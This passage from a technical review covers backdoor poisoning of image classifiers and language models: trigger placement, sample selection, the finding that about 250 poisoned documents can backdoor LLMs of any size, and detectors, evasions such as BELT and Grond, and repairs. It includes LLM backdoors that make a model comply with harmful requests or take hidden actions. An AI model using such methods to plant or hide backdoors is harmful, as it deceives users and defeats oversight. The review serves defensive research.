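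No position or colour worked best everywhere. A black square in the corner of an MNIST digit did little because the background there is already black. Small squares in the middle of the image usually failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they overlap the object. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the middle was the best place and the corners mostly failed. An attacker who knows the dataset can account for some of these differences, but the best choice also varied with the victim's network.

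Covering the whole image didn't make up for a trigger's faintness. Abad and colleagues also tested SSBA and WaNet, which change the whole image almost imperceptibly. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SSBA's success rate reached at most 50% and WaNet's at most 12%. At 2%, SSBA reached 90% and WaNet 59%, while the small square reached 99%. The less visible triggers therefore needed more poisoned images, as one would expect if the strength of the change matters more than its area.

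All of these classifiers used transfer learning, in which the victim takes someone else's trained network and retrains only the last part. This seems to make backdoors harder to plant. When the researchers retrained only the final layer of AlexNet, an older image network, the attack success rate was nearly zero, and the backdoor began to work only when they retrained more layers. That fits the idea that frozen features cannot adapt to the trigger, but three other networks learned the backdoor with most of their layers frozen. The researchers suspect that AlexNet's use of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also played a part.

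### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also make the same trigger and the same number of images more effective by choosing carefully which images to poison. Yang and colleagues' method poisons the most central image in each region of the feature space. It measures similarity with a publicly available image network, so the attacker doesn't need to train a substitute or know anything about the victim's network.

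Their reasoning starts from what poisoning does to training. Replacing a clean image with a poisoned one changes the push on the network's parameters. Ideally, the few images that the attacker can afford would together push in the same direction as the average over all candidates. Yang and colleagues show that, for a small training step, the error in this approximation is at most

η (L √Δ + M Γ)

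Here Δ is the shortfall in feature coverage. *L* describes how quickly an image's effect changes as its features change, *M* is the largest effect of any chosen image, and η is the size of the step. The remaining quantity, Γ, measures whether the poisoned images represent equal shares of the candidates:

Γ = Σₛ |wₛ − 1/B|

*B* is the number of poisoned images and *wₛ* is the share of candidates whose nearest poisoned image is *s*. With 20 poisoned images, each should represent 5% of the candidates. If one represents 24% and the others 4% each, Γ is 0.38. The crowded region around that one image then has too little influence on training, even if every candidate has a poisoned image fairly close by.

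The table gives the mean attack success rates over five runs. Imagenette is a ten-class selection from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Random choice | One per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 20 | 0.04% | 81.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 20 | 0.04% | 87.3% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 150 | 0.15% | 83.8% | 93.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 100 | 0.10% | 93.3% | 98.2% |
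| Imagenette | BadNets | 23 | 0.25% | 68.3% | 96.1% |
| Imagenette | Blended | 94 | 1.00% | 86.3% | 95.0% |

The paper's headline figure, 96.30%, is the mean of the last column, which covers three datasets, two triggers and poisoning rates that differ by a factor of 25, so it is not the result for 20 images on CIFAR-10. Random choice averages about 83% over the same six settings.

Further tests with the CIFAR-10 patch help explain the gain. A random selection with the same mix of classes scored 11 percentage points lower, so spreading the poison across classes isn't enough. Choosing a random image from each region instead of the central one lowered the score by 7.4 points. Poisoned images apparently work best when they are typical of many others.

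The advantage held when the victim used a different kind of network or training method, although the success rate fell to 89.7% on a transformer, a type of network quite different from the usual image classifiers. Unlike some earlier attacks, the method requires the attacker to see the whole clean dataset and choose freely from it. That is possible for a dataset owner, but usually not for someone who slips a few files into a collection that others are assembling.

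### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web. Anyone can post text on the web, but nobody outside the company training the model knows what else the collection contains. Earlier research described the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to write 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to poison a model that trains on 260 billion.

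Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, generally on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

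The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller, yet the backdoor worked about equally well.

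Larger models in this experiment also had more training data, so model size could have hidden a weakening effect of clean data. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text as well, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share. They found the same in three other settings:

- They continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, it reached similar success after the same number of poisoned examples.
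- They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that they trained an already finished model further on a smaller dataset, so that the trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.
- They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. It passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

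A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it does little to make the model unlearn the response. The backdoor then depends on how many times the model is trained to produce that response. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same training step, so they suggest that the number of separate steps that include poison is important.

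Seddik and Seddik present their calculation as the theoretical counterpart of this finding, but it matches only loosely. By their formula, if the poisoned share fell 22-fold, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times stronger to compensate with feature learning, or 4.7 times stronger without it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase throughout. Feature learning makes their result less surprising, but the one-neuron model still predicts that the backdoor would weaken somewhat, which they did not observe.

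Even if the number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant, 250 is not a universal threshold. When Souly and colleagues reduced the step size in fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Producing gibberish is one of the simplest things a backdoor can do, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to take a hidden action. Whether a backdoor formed again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but none formed with fewer than 750.

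Companies train a pretrained model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of that training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a backdoor from pretraining can survive further training on clean data. The backdoor worked more often in the larger models tested, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters.

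### When clean data strengthens the poison

In all of this work, clean data either weakens the backdoor or makes no difference to whether it forms. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the backdoor hardly formed without clean data.

Their simplest example uses MNIST. They took a network that could already read digits and fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label "7". The training set also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned in training, the network read only 9.8% of them as 7.

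Next they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, with correct labels and no trigger patch. The success rate on 5, 6, 8 and 9 rose to 60.5%, although the poisoned share of the training set had fallen from 20% to about 4%. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of these digits as 7. When the researchers instead added 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the success rate fell to 6.2%.

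In the undiluted data, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 has both the patch and the label "7". The network can fit these examples by learning to classify those digit shapes as 7, and it may then rely little on the patch. Clean images of the same digits contradict that rule, so the patch becomes the better predictor of the label "7". The patch then causes other digits to be classified as 7 too.

The same thing happened in language models. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained numbers and no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, a copy trained on the mixture answered in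 German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't.

Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the full mixture still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was greatest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

The researchers summarise their explanation in a small regression model, which predicts how much of the trait the trained model shows when it sees the trigger:

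L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here *nₚ* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The number of poisoned examples still limits *L*, which cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/nₚ) however much clean data is added. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

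Dilution does not always help an attacker. The German backdoor disappeared when general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists. Adding more clean lists also weakened the backdoor at very low poisoning rates, where the average training step contained less than one poisoned example. A second model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, a result the regression model cannot explain.

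The language experiments also used only two small models and purpose-built data. In nearly all of them, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining or in the full fine-tuning of a larger model.

Even so, in the digit experiment the poisoned share fell by a factor of five while the trigger spread to four digits on which it had never appeared in training. A low poisoning rate therefore need not mean that a trigger will work on only a few classes. Someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could find almost no backdoor, then create one by mixing the batch with clean data. But a low rate doesn't hide the individual examples. Yang and colleagues' 20 images still carry false labels, and each of the 250 documents still ends in gibberish.

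## What gives a hidden trigger away?

A backdoor can leave signs in the training data, the trained network and the network's outputs. Most detectors look for one kind of sign. An attacker who removes that sign may leave the others in place or even strengthen them.

### The image and its label

Dirty-label poisoning leaves the most obvious sign, since anyone who opens the file sees a frog labelled "airplane". A method such as Deep k-NN can make a similar check automatically. It converts each training image to features, finds its nearest neighbours and flags the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. It can also catch a correctly labelled image whose features an attacker has pushed towards another class.

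People are bad at spotting poisoned images when the labels are correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and altered features, which is close to chance.

### Clusters in the network's features

A network can label a patched frog and a real airplane "airplane" and still represent them differently inside. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on that difference. They train a network on the suspect data, take the features *R(xᵢ)* of all the examples with one label, and compute the average, *R̂*. Next they subtract the average from each example's features and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of that matrix gives a unit vector *v*,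 the direction in which the examples spread out most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples of each label and retrains the network. In the original tests, this often removed every poisoned example. The retrained network's error rate on triggered images was then within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

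To see why the score works, suppose poisoned examples make up a share ε of one label's examples, and the average features of the poisoned and clean groups lie a distance *d* apart. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the spread along the line between the two averages. If 500 poisoned images join 5,000 real airplanes, ε is 1/11 and the gap adds about 0.083*d*². When this exceeds the ordinary variation among airplanes, *v* points from one group towards the other. The poisoned group's centre lies ten times as far from the overall average as the clean group's, so typical scores differ by a factor of about 100.

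With only 20 poisoned images, the gap adds about 0.004*d*², a twentieth as much. The direction *v* may then follow some natural difference, such as whether an aircraft is in the air or on the ground, in which case the scores don't help detect the trigger. A low poisoning rate therefore helps a backdoor evade this filter.

Poisoned images can also evade the filter because their features are too close to those of clean images. Saha and colleagues tested the filter on their hidden-trigger attack, with 100 poisoned images in the target class. They gave it the target class to search and let it flag 135 images. It found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best result.

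Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, try to remove the cluster from attacks that use an ordinary trigger. They add the trigger to extra images but keep the correct labels. These cover examples prevent the network from relying on the trigger alone to predict the target class. It has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, so the poisoned images no longer form a separate group. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by training with several weaker variants of the trigger and using a stronger one at test time.

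Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested the patch version of the attack with cover examples against a filter called confusion training. The filter mixes randomly labelled clean images into the training, which destroys the link between an object and its label but leaves the link between the trigger and the target. It then flags the examples whose given labels the network still predicts. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it found all 2,500 BadNets images but only 1,808 of the 2,500 from the attack with cover examples. At 0.5%, it found all 250 BadNets images but only 160 of the 250 from the other attack. At 1%, however, it found 494 of the 500 images from the attack with cover examples, though with 570 false alarms. That attack's success rate was at least 99.9% throughout.

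*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every detector has to assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, relies on evidence about the particular attack instead. An expert first verifies 22 training images on CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset then measures how similar every other image is to those 22. The estimated probability that image *i* is poisoned is

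ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(κ·simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(κ·simᵢⱼ)

where *gⱼ* is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, simᵢⱼ is the similarity of the features, and κ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE discards the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. Because it fits no parameters to the 22 images, it cannot overfit them.

Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images, or a tenth of the target class. Three of them, the Wicked attacks, use a familiar trigger and choose which images to poison. The table gives the attack success rate after each filter. Activation clustering splits each class's features into two groups and removes the smaller one. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first estimating the normal variation of the class.

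| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG (sine wave) | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

SAGE lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on Narcissus and by at most 0.5 on the others. A filter called FLARE cut the success rate of the Wicked attacks further, to 10% or less, but clean accuracy was then only 46% to 55%.

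SAGE is the most consistent filter in the table, but a backdoor that succeeds 46% of the time still works. SAGE also needs those two verified poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert checking images at random must examine about 200 to find two, and the number rises to nearly 5,000 if the dataset contains only 20 poisoned images. The expert must also be much better at spotting poisoned images than the annotators who missed 86%. SAGE also assumes that the unverified poisoned images resemble the verified ones. An attacker could deliberately vary them, and Han and colleagues have not tested that.

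### The search for a small trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the trigger in the model itself, using a small set of clean images. For each class *t*, they look for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that solve

minimise Σₓ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The first term rewards a change that sends every clean image to class *t*. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises changes that cover a lot of the image. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

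In a clean model, turning every image into an airplane takes a large change, and the same is true of the other classes. A backdoor creates a short path to one class, because a small square is enough. The detector therefore compares the mask sizes *Sₜ* = ‖*m*‖₁ across classes:

Aₜ = |Sₜ − median(S)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its anomaly index *Aₜ* exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the median mask size in a traffic-sign model is 64.5, the denominator (1.4826 × MAD) is 13.2 and one class has a mask of size 16.1. Its index is about 3.7, so the detector reports a backdoor. If every class were a target, no mask would be unusually small compared with the others.

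This test suits local triggers, such as a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which corresponds to a mask of size 9. The Blended trigger fits the same formula, but its mask has a value of α at every pixel. At α = 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, the mask's size is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, which would not stand out from the others. The search can still succeed if the network also responds to a small part of the blended picture, and Xu and colleagues count Blended among the attacks that such methods handle well. Image warping is harder to detect because no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches limited to the pixels miss triggers such as a change of image style.

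Hiding a trigger from people can therefore expose it to this detector. Shrinking a patch makes it less noticeable in a photograph, but it also shrinks the mask and makes the outlier more extreme. A large cartoon over the whole image is easy to see but may produce a mask of ordinary size.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, compared detectors on a range of attacks. Neural Cleanse did well on BadNets but poorly on more complex triggers. Across all attacks, it detected 53% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 54% on traffic signs and 61% on Tiny-ImageNet, and it wrongly flagged between 13% and 18% of the clean models. It also took more than 24 hours to inspect one transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

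Neural Cleanse doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because most backdoors respond to approximate versions. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removes that tolerance by having the attacker make two sets of images, one with the full trigger and the target label, and one with a random 20% of the trigger missing and the correct label. To fit both, the network has to learn to give the target label only when the trigger is complete. The cover examples of Qi and colleagues have a different purpose, which is to blur the cluster in the features.

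Qiu and colleagues use "exclusivity" to measure how closely a trigger must match the original to activate the backdoor. At 0%, the backdoor responds even to the most distorted trigger that the pixel values allow, and at 100% it responds only to the exact one. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 1%, BELT raised the exclusivity of a 6-by-6 BadNets patch from 0% to 84.6%. The attack success rate was 99.98%, and clean accuracy was 94.9%, about the same as without poisoning. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all three datasets because its anomaly index stayed below 2. For the Blended attack, exclusivity rose only from 1% to 16%.

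BELT also made backdoored models harder to detect with MNTD, a classifier trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models. The probability that MNTD ranked a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one fell from 95.6% to 75.8%. However, the attack success rate also fell, from 99.7% to 85.3%, in the small networks used for that test.

All of this requires changing only the data, so a dataset owner could do it too. However, the trigger then tolerates less change, which could make a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, unreliable.

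### Traces in the parameters

Some attacks that are hard for people to see stand out in the network's internal features. Xu and colleagues note that warped and other nearly invisible triggers can form clearer feature clusters than BadNets or Blended triggers do. They suggest that a tiny change in the pixels must produce a stronger internal response to change the network's output.

They measured that reaction, neuron by neuron, as the average change in output when the trigger appears:

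TACₖ = (1/n) Σₓ ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(T(x))‖

Here *fₖ* is the output of neuron *k*, *T* adds the trigger, and the sum runs over *n* clean images. In ten attacks, a few neurons reacted to the trigger far more than the rest. Setting their weights to zero disabled the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. A defender can't use this calculation directly because it requires the trigger, but practical methods of repairing a model also rely on the backdoor being concentrated in a few neurons.

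Xu and colleagues' own attack, Grond, spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Its trigger, much like that of Narcissus, is a faint pattern that pushes images towards the target class, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. After every pass through the training data, the attacker estimates how strongly each neuron can amplify a change in its input. If a neuron's estimate is unusually high for its layer, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's average. Further training then rebuilds the backdoor from smaller contributions.

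Neural Cleanse flagged five of 20 Grond models trained at a 5% poisoning rate, two of 20 at 1% and one of 20 at 0.5%. Two detectors that search the features for a trigger flagged none of the 60 models. In the main experiments, attack success rates at those three poisoning rates were 98.0%, 93.5% and 92.9%, with clean accuracy between 93.4% and 94.4%.

Grond's poisoned images are easier to detect at high poisoning rates. At 5%, or half of the target class on CIFAR-10, confusion training found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images. At 0.5%, it found 90 of 250 and falsely flagged 6,738 clean images. More importantly, Grond requires control of the training run, so a dataset owner cannot use it.

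Yu and colleagues look for a trace in the network's head, the last part, which turns features into class scores. In the simplest case, the score for class *i* is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where *h* is the list of features and *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are parameters. For the trigger to override everything else in an image, the target class often ends up with an enlarged region of feature space. Their detector, HTell, skips the image and feeds random numbers into the head in place of *h*. It averages the probability that each class receives over these random probes, and reports a backdoor if the highest average exceeds a threshold. It needs no images and no search for a trigger.

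On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean models, taking 12.7 milliseconds per model. It detected all 44 models with the patch attack of Qi and colleagues, which hides the cluster in the features but leaves the backdoor detectable in the head. Most of the backdoored models had a poisoning rate of 10%, but in a separate test at 1%, HTell still detected 43 of 48.

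HTell needs a type of probe and a threshold chosen for each architecture, and Yu and colleagues first trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose them. Clean-label backdoors don't always favour one class in this way, so for those they compared the whole pattern of outputs with that of known clean models. This variant found 86 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones. Even at the lower false-alarm rate of 2.1%, most flagged models can be clean when backdoors are rare. In a collection of 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, HTell would find about 10 and wrongly flag about 210 others.

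An attacker who controls training can evade this detection method by fixing the head's parameters before planting the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, this lowered detection to 10.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Moving the probes one block earlier in the network restored detection to 92.1%. Yu and colleagues do not include BELT or Grond in their list of attacks.

### Responses to altered inputs

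A strong trigger dominates an image, so the network keeps giving the target label even when the rest of the image changes. STRIP, a detector for incoming queries, lays clean images over the input and records the predictions. These vary for an ordinary photograph but tend to stay the same for a triggered one, which gives them low entropy (little spread). SentiNet finds the region that most influenced the prediction and checks whether it has the same effect on other images.

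STRIP and SentiNet both depend on a trigger that still works after being altered. Qiu and colleagues tested STRIP on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. With ordinary BadNets, the two groups had clearly different entropies, but with BELT they largely overlapped, because laying another image over BELT's trigger alters it enough to stop it working. SentiNet also failed against BELT, perhaps because the region it cuts out often contains only part of the trigger.

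### Can the trigger rule stay secret?

Each of these evasions defeats particular detectors, but a better detector may catch it. A stronger kind of secrecy, like that of cryptography, would let the attacker use a trigger rule that nobody else could feasibly work out. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot achieve this through the labels of poisoned data alone.

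Let *V(x)* be 1 if input *x* counts as a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows *V*, labels a set of examples accordingly and trains a model on them. Afterwards, anyone can give the model a new input and see whether the backdoor responds. If the attack worked, the response agrees with *V* on most inputs, so the training procedure has learned *V* from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and responds to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's error rate is at most

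ε₁ · Pr(V = 1) + ε₀ · Pr(V = 0)

Conversely, if no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, none can plant it by poisoning labels. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help, because the key can influence the model only through those labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' copies reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples. On three published text backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and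 word statistics, the defenders' accuracy was again close to the attackers', at 80% to 88% compared with 79% to 90%.

The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples that include triggers, which may be hard to get. A defender who can recognise the harmful output can label inputs by running the model, but finding inputs that cause that output is much harder. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, a million ordinary queries may not contain it once. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests that triggers could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from the investigation of an attack. A defender who holds the poisoned dataset has many examples with triggers but doesn't know which ones they are, and SAGE's expert has to supply the same information.

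In one of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor responded only when an input contained all of *k* chosen strings. A program called Piccolo searched the model for likely triggers, and the defender labelled its suggestions by running the model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. A more complicated trigger can therefore stay hidden in practice, even though the theorem rules this out in principle.

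The theorem also doesn't cover several attacks described earlier. It assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, and that the secret reaches the model only through labels. Sleeper Agent hides information in the pixels of correctly labelled images, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Strictly, the theorem also doesn't apply to attacks that train with a faint trigger and use a stronger one later. Nobody has shown that these attacks achieve cryptographic secrecy, but Kaneko's proof doesn't rule it out.

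*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how an attacker with control over any model can add a backdoor to it using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to tell it from the original. Someone who inspects the parameters might still notice the part that checks signatures.

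The second construction applies to a family of models that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. A defender who sees the complete trained model and all its training data still cannot feasibly detect the backdoor.

Someone who can only poison data can't use either construction, because the first requires changing the model directly and the second requires controlling the randomness in training. Whenever a dataset owner runs an ownership test, whoever runs the suspect model can record the triggered queries and answers, which are the kind of labelled trigger observations that Kaneko's defender needs.

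## Can a backdoor be removed from a trained model?

A repair works if it brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy about where it was. Neither measure is enough on its own. If the target label is "airplane", a CIFAR-10 model that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero, but its clean accuracy is only 10%. An unrepaired backdoored model has excellent clean accuracy even though its backdoor still works.

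Even the two numbers together can miss a failure. Suppose a repaired model stops reading triggered stop signs as speed limits but now reads them as parking signs. The attack success rate is zero, and the car still doesn't stop. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measure recovery accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model labels correctly, and compare it with the original clean accuracy:

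shortfall = (clean accuracy before − recovery accuracy after) / clean accuracy before

If clean accuracy was 94% and the repaired model labels 60% of triggered images correctly, the shortfall is 36%.

A defender can measure a model's accuracy on clean inputs but usually has no triggered inputs to test whether the backdoor still works. They therefore can't confirm that a repair removed the backdoor, or adjust the repair's settings until it does.

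### Repairing a finished model

Most repairs start from a finished model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. Fine-tuning, the simplest, continues training on those images, but it can leave the backdoor in place because the images never contain the trigger. If a neuron responds only to the trigger, it outputs zero on clean images, so the weights leading out of it don't affect the loss and training doesn't change them.

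Dunnett and colleagues describe two studies in which plain fine-tuning largely failed to remove backdoors. One of them proposed a variant, FT-SAM, that disturbs the network more. At each step, FT-SAM finds the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on the clean images, then trains the network to do well despite that change. It allows larger changes to larger weights, because larger weights tend to belong to the neurons that react most to the trigger.

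Fine-pruning uses the idleness of the trigger's neurons to find them. The defender takes three steps:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average output of each filter in the last convolutional layer, the final layer of pattern detectors.
2. Delete the filters with the lowest averages, one after another, until accuracy on some held-back clean images drops below a chosen limit.
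3. Fine-tune what remains to recover the lost accuracy.

Adversarial neuron pruning looks for fragile neurons instead of idle ones. Its designers found that small changes to the weights cause more errors in a backdoored network than in a clean one, and that these errors lean towards the target class. They give each filter a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and solve

minimise over m: λ L(m·w) + (1 − λ) max L((m + ξ)·w)

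Here *L* is the loss on the clean images, *w* the weights, and the maximum is over changes ξ of at most ε in either direction. The first term protects filters that clean accuracy depends on. The second lowers the mask value of filters that increase the loss a lot when their weights change slightly. The defender then deletes the filters with low mask values.

Neural attention distillation uses two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on the clean images and makes it the teacher, while the other, still backdoored, becomes the student. At each layer, the method combines the outputs *fᵢ* of all the channels into a map of where in the image the network responds most strongly:

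A(x) = Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|ᵖ

The power *p* is greater than 1, so strong responses count for more. The student then trains on the clean images with an added penalty for any difference between its maps and the teacher's.

Other repairs begin by approximating the trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs it as a mask and a pattern. The defender can then add these to clean images, keep the correct labels and train the network to ignore them. The reconstruction has to be for the right class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which makes this correction in a small set of added parameters, reports that erasing a supposed trigger for the wrong class left the attack success rate unchanged.

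I-BAU doesn't require the defender to identify the target class. It solves

minimise over θ: max L(x + δ, y; θ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

I-BAU alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the one small change δ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. In a backdoored network, that change may act much like the trigger. The outer step adjusts the parameters θ so that the network labels the altered images correctly. Simple alternation proved unstable because the search for δ stops short of the true maximum, so I-BAU also estimates how δ would shift as the parameters change.

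The table summarises what each method needs and which backdoors are likely to survive it. The last column is based mainly on how the methods work, because experiments seldom show which property of the trigger caused a failure.

| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Clean images | Those that use neurons idle on clean images |
| Fine-pruning | Clean images, with some held back to check accuracy | Those that share neurons with ordinary features or, like Grond, spread over many |
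| Adversarial neuron pruning | Clean images; a follow-up study on CIFAR-10 found it ineffective with fewer than 100 | Those whose neurons are no more fragile than others |
| Neural attention distillation | Clean images | Those that survive fine-tuning, since the teacher then has the backdoor too |
| Unlearning a reconstructed trigger | Clean images and the correct target class | Warps and other triggers that the search cannot reproduce |
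| I-BAU | Clean images, enough to estimate how δ shifts | Those with triggers unlike any small change shared by all images |

### How well the repairs work

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 repair methods against eight attacks, including BadNets, Blended, the sine wave, SSBA, IAB and WaNet. They combined the attacks with three datasets, four network architectures and three poisoning ratios to make 288 attack scenarios. They ran the methods with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten random selections of images, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

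Most newer methods did not clearly beat fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning, which both date from 2018. None of the newer pruning methods had better median results than fine-pruning, although adversarial neuron pruning and three others came close. Neural attention distillation roughly matched plain fine-tuning, and I-BAU did worse on all three measures. Only FT-SAM and SAU were better than fine-tuning at stopping the backdoor and restoring correct labels, but both reduced clean accuracy more. SAU resembles I-BAU but finds a separate change for each image, favouring changes that fool the original and repaired networks in the same way.

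The medians make the pruning methods look safer than they are. Fine-pruning, for example, had a low median attack success rate, but the backdoor survived in a long tail of cases, and a defender cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

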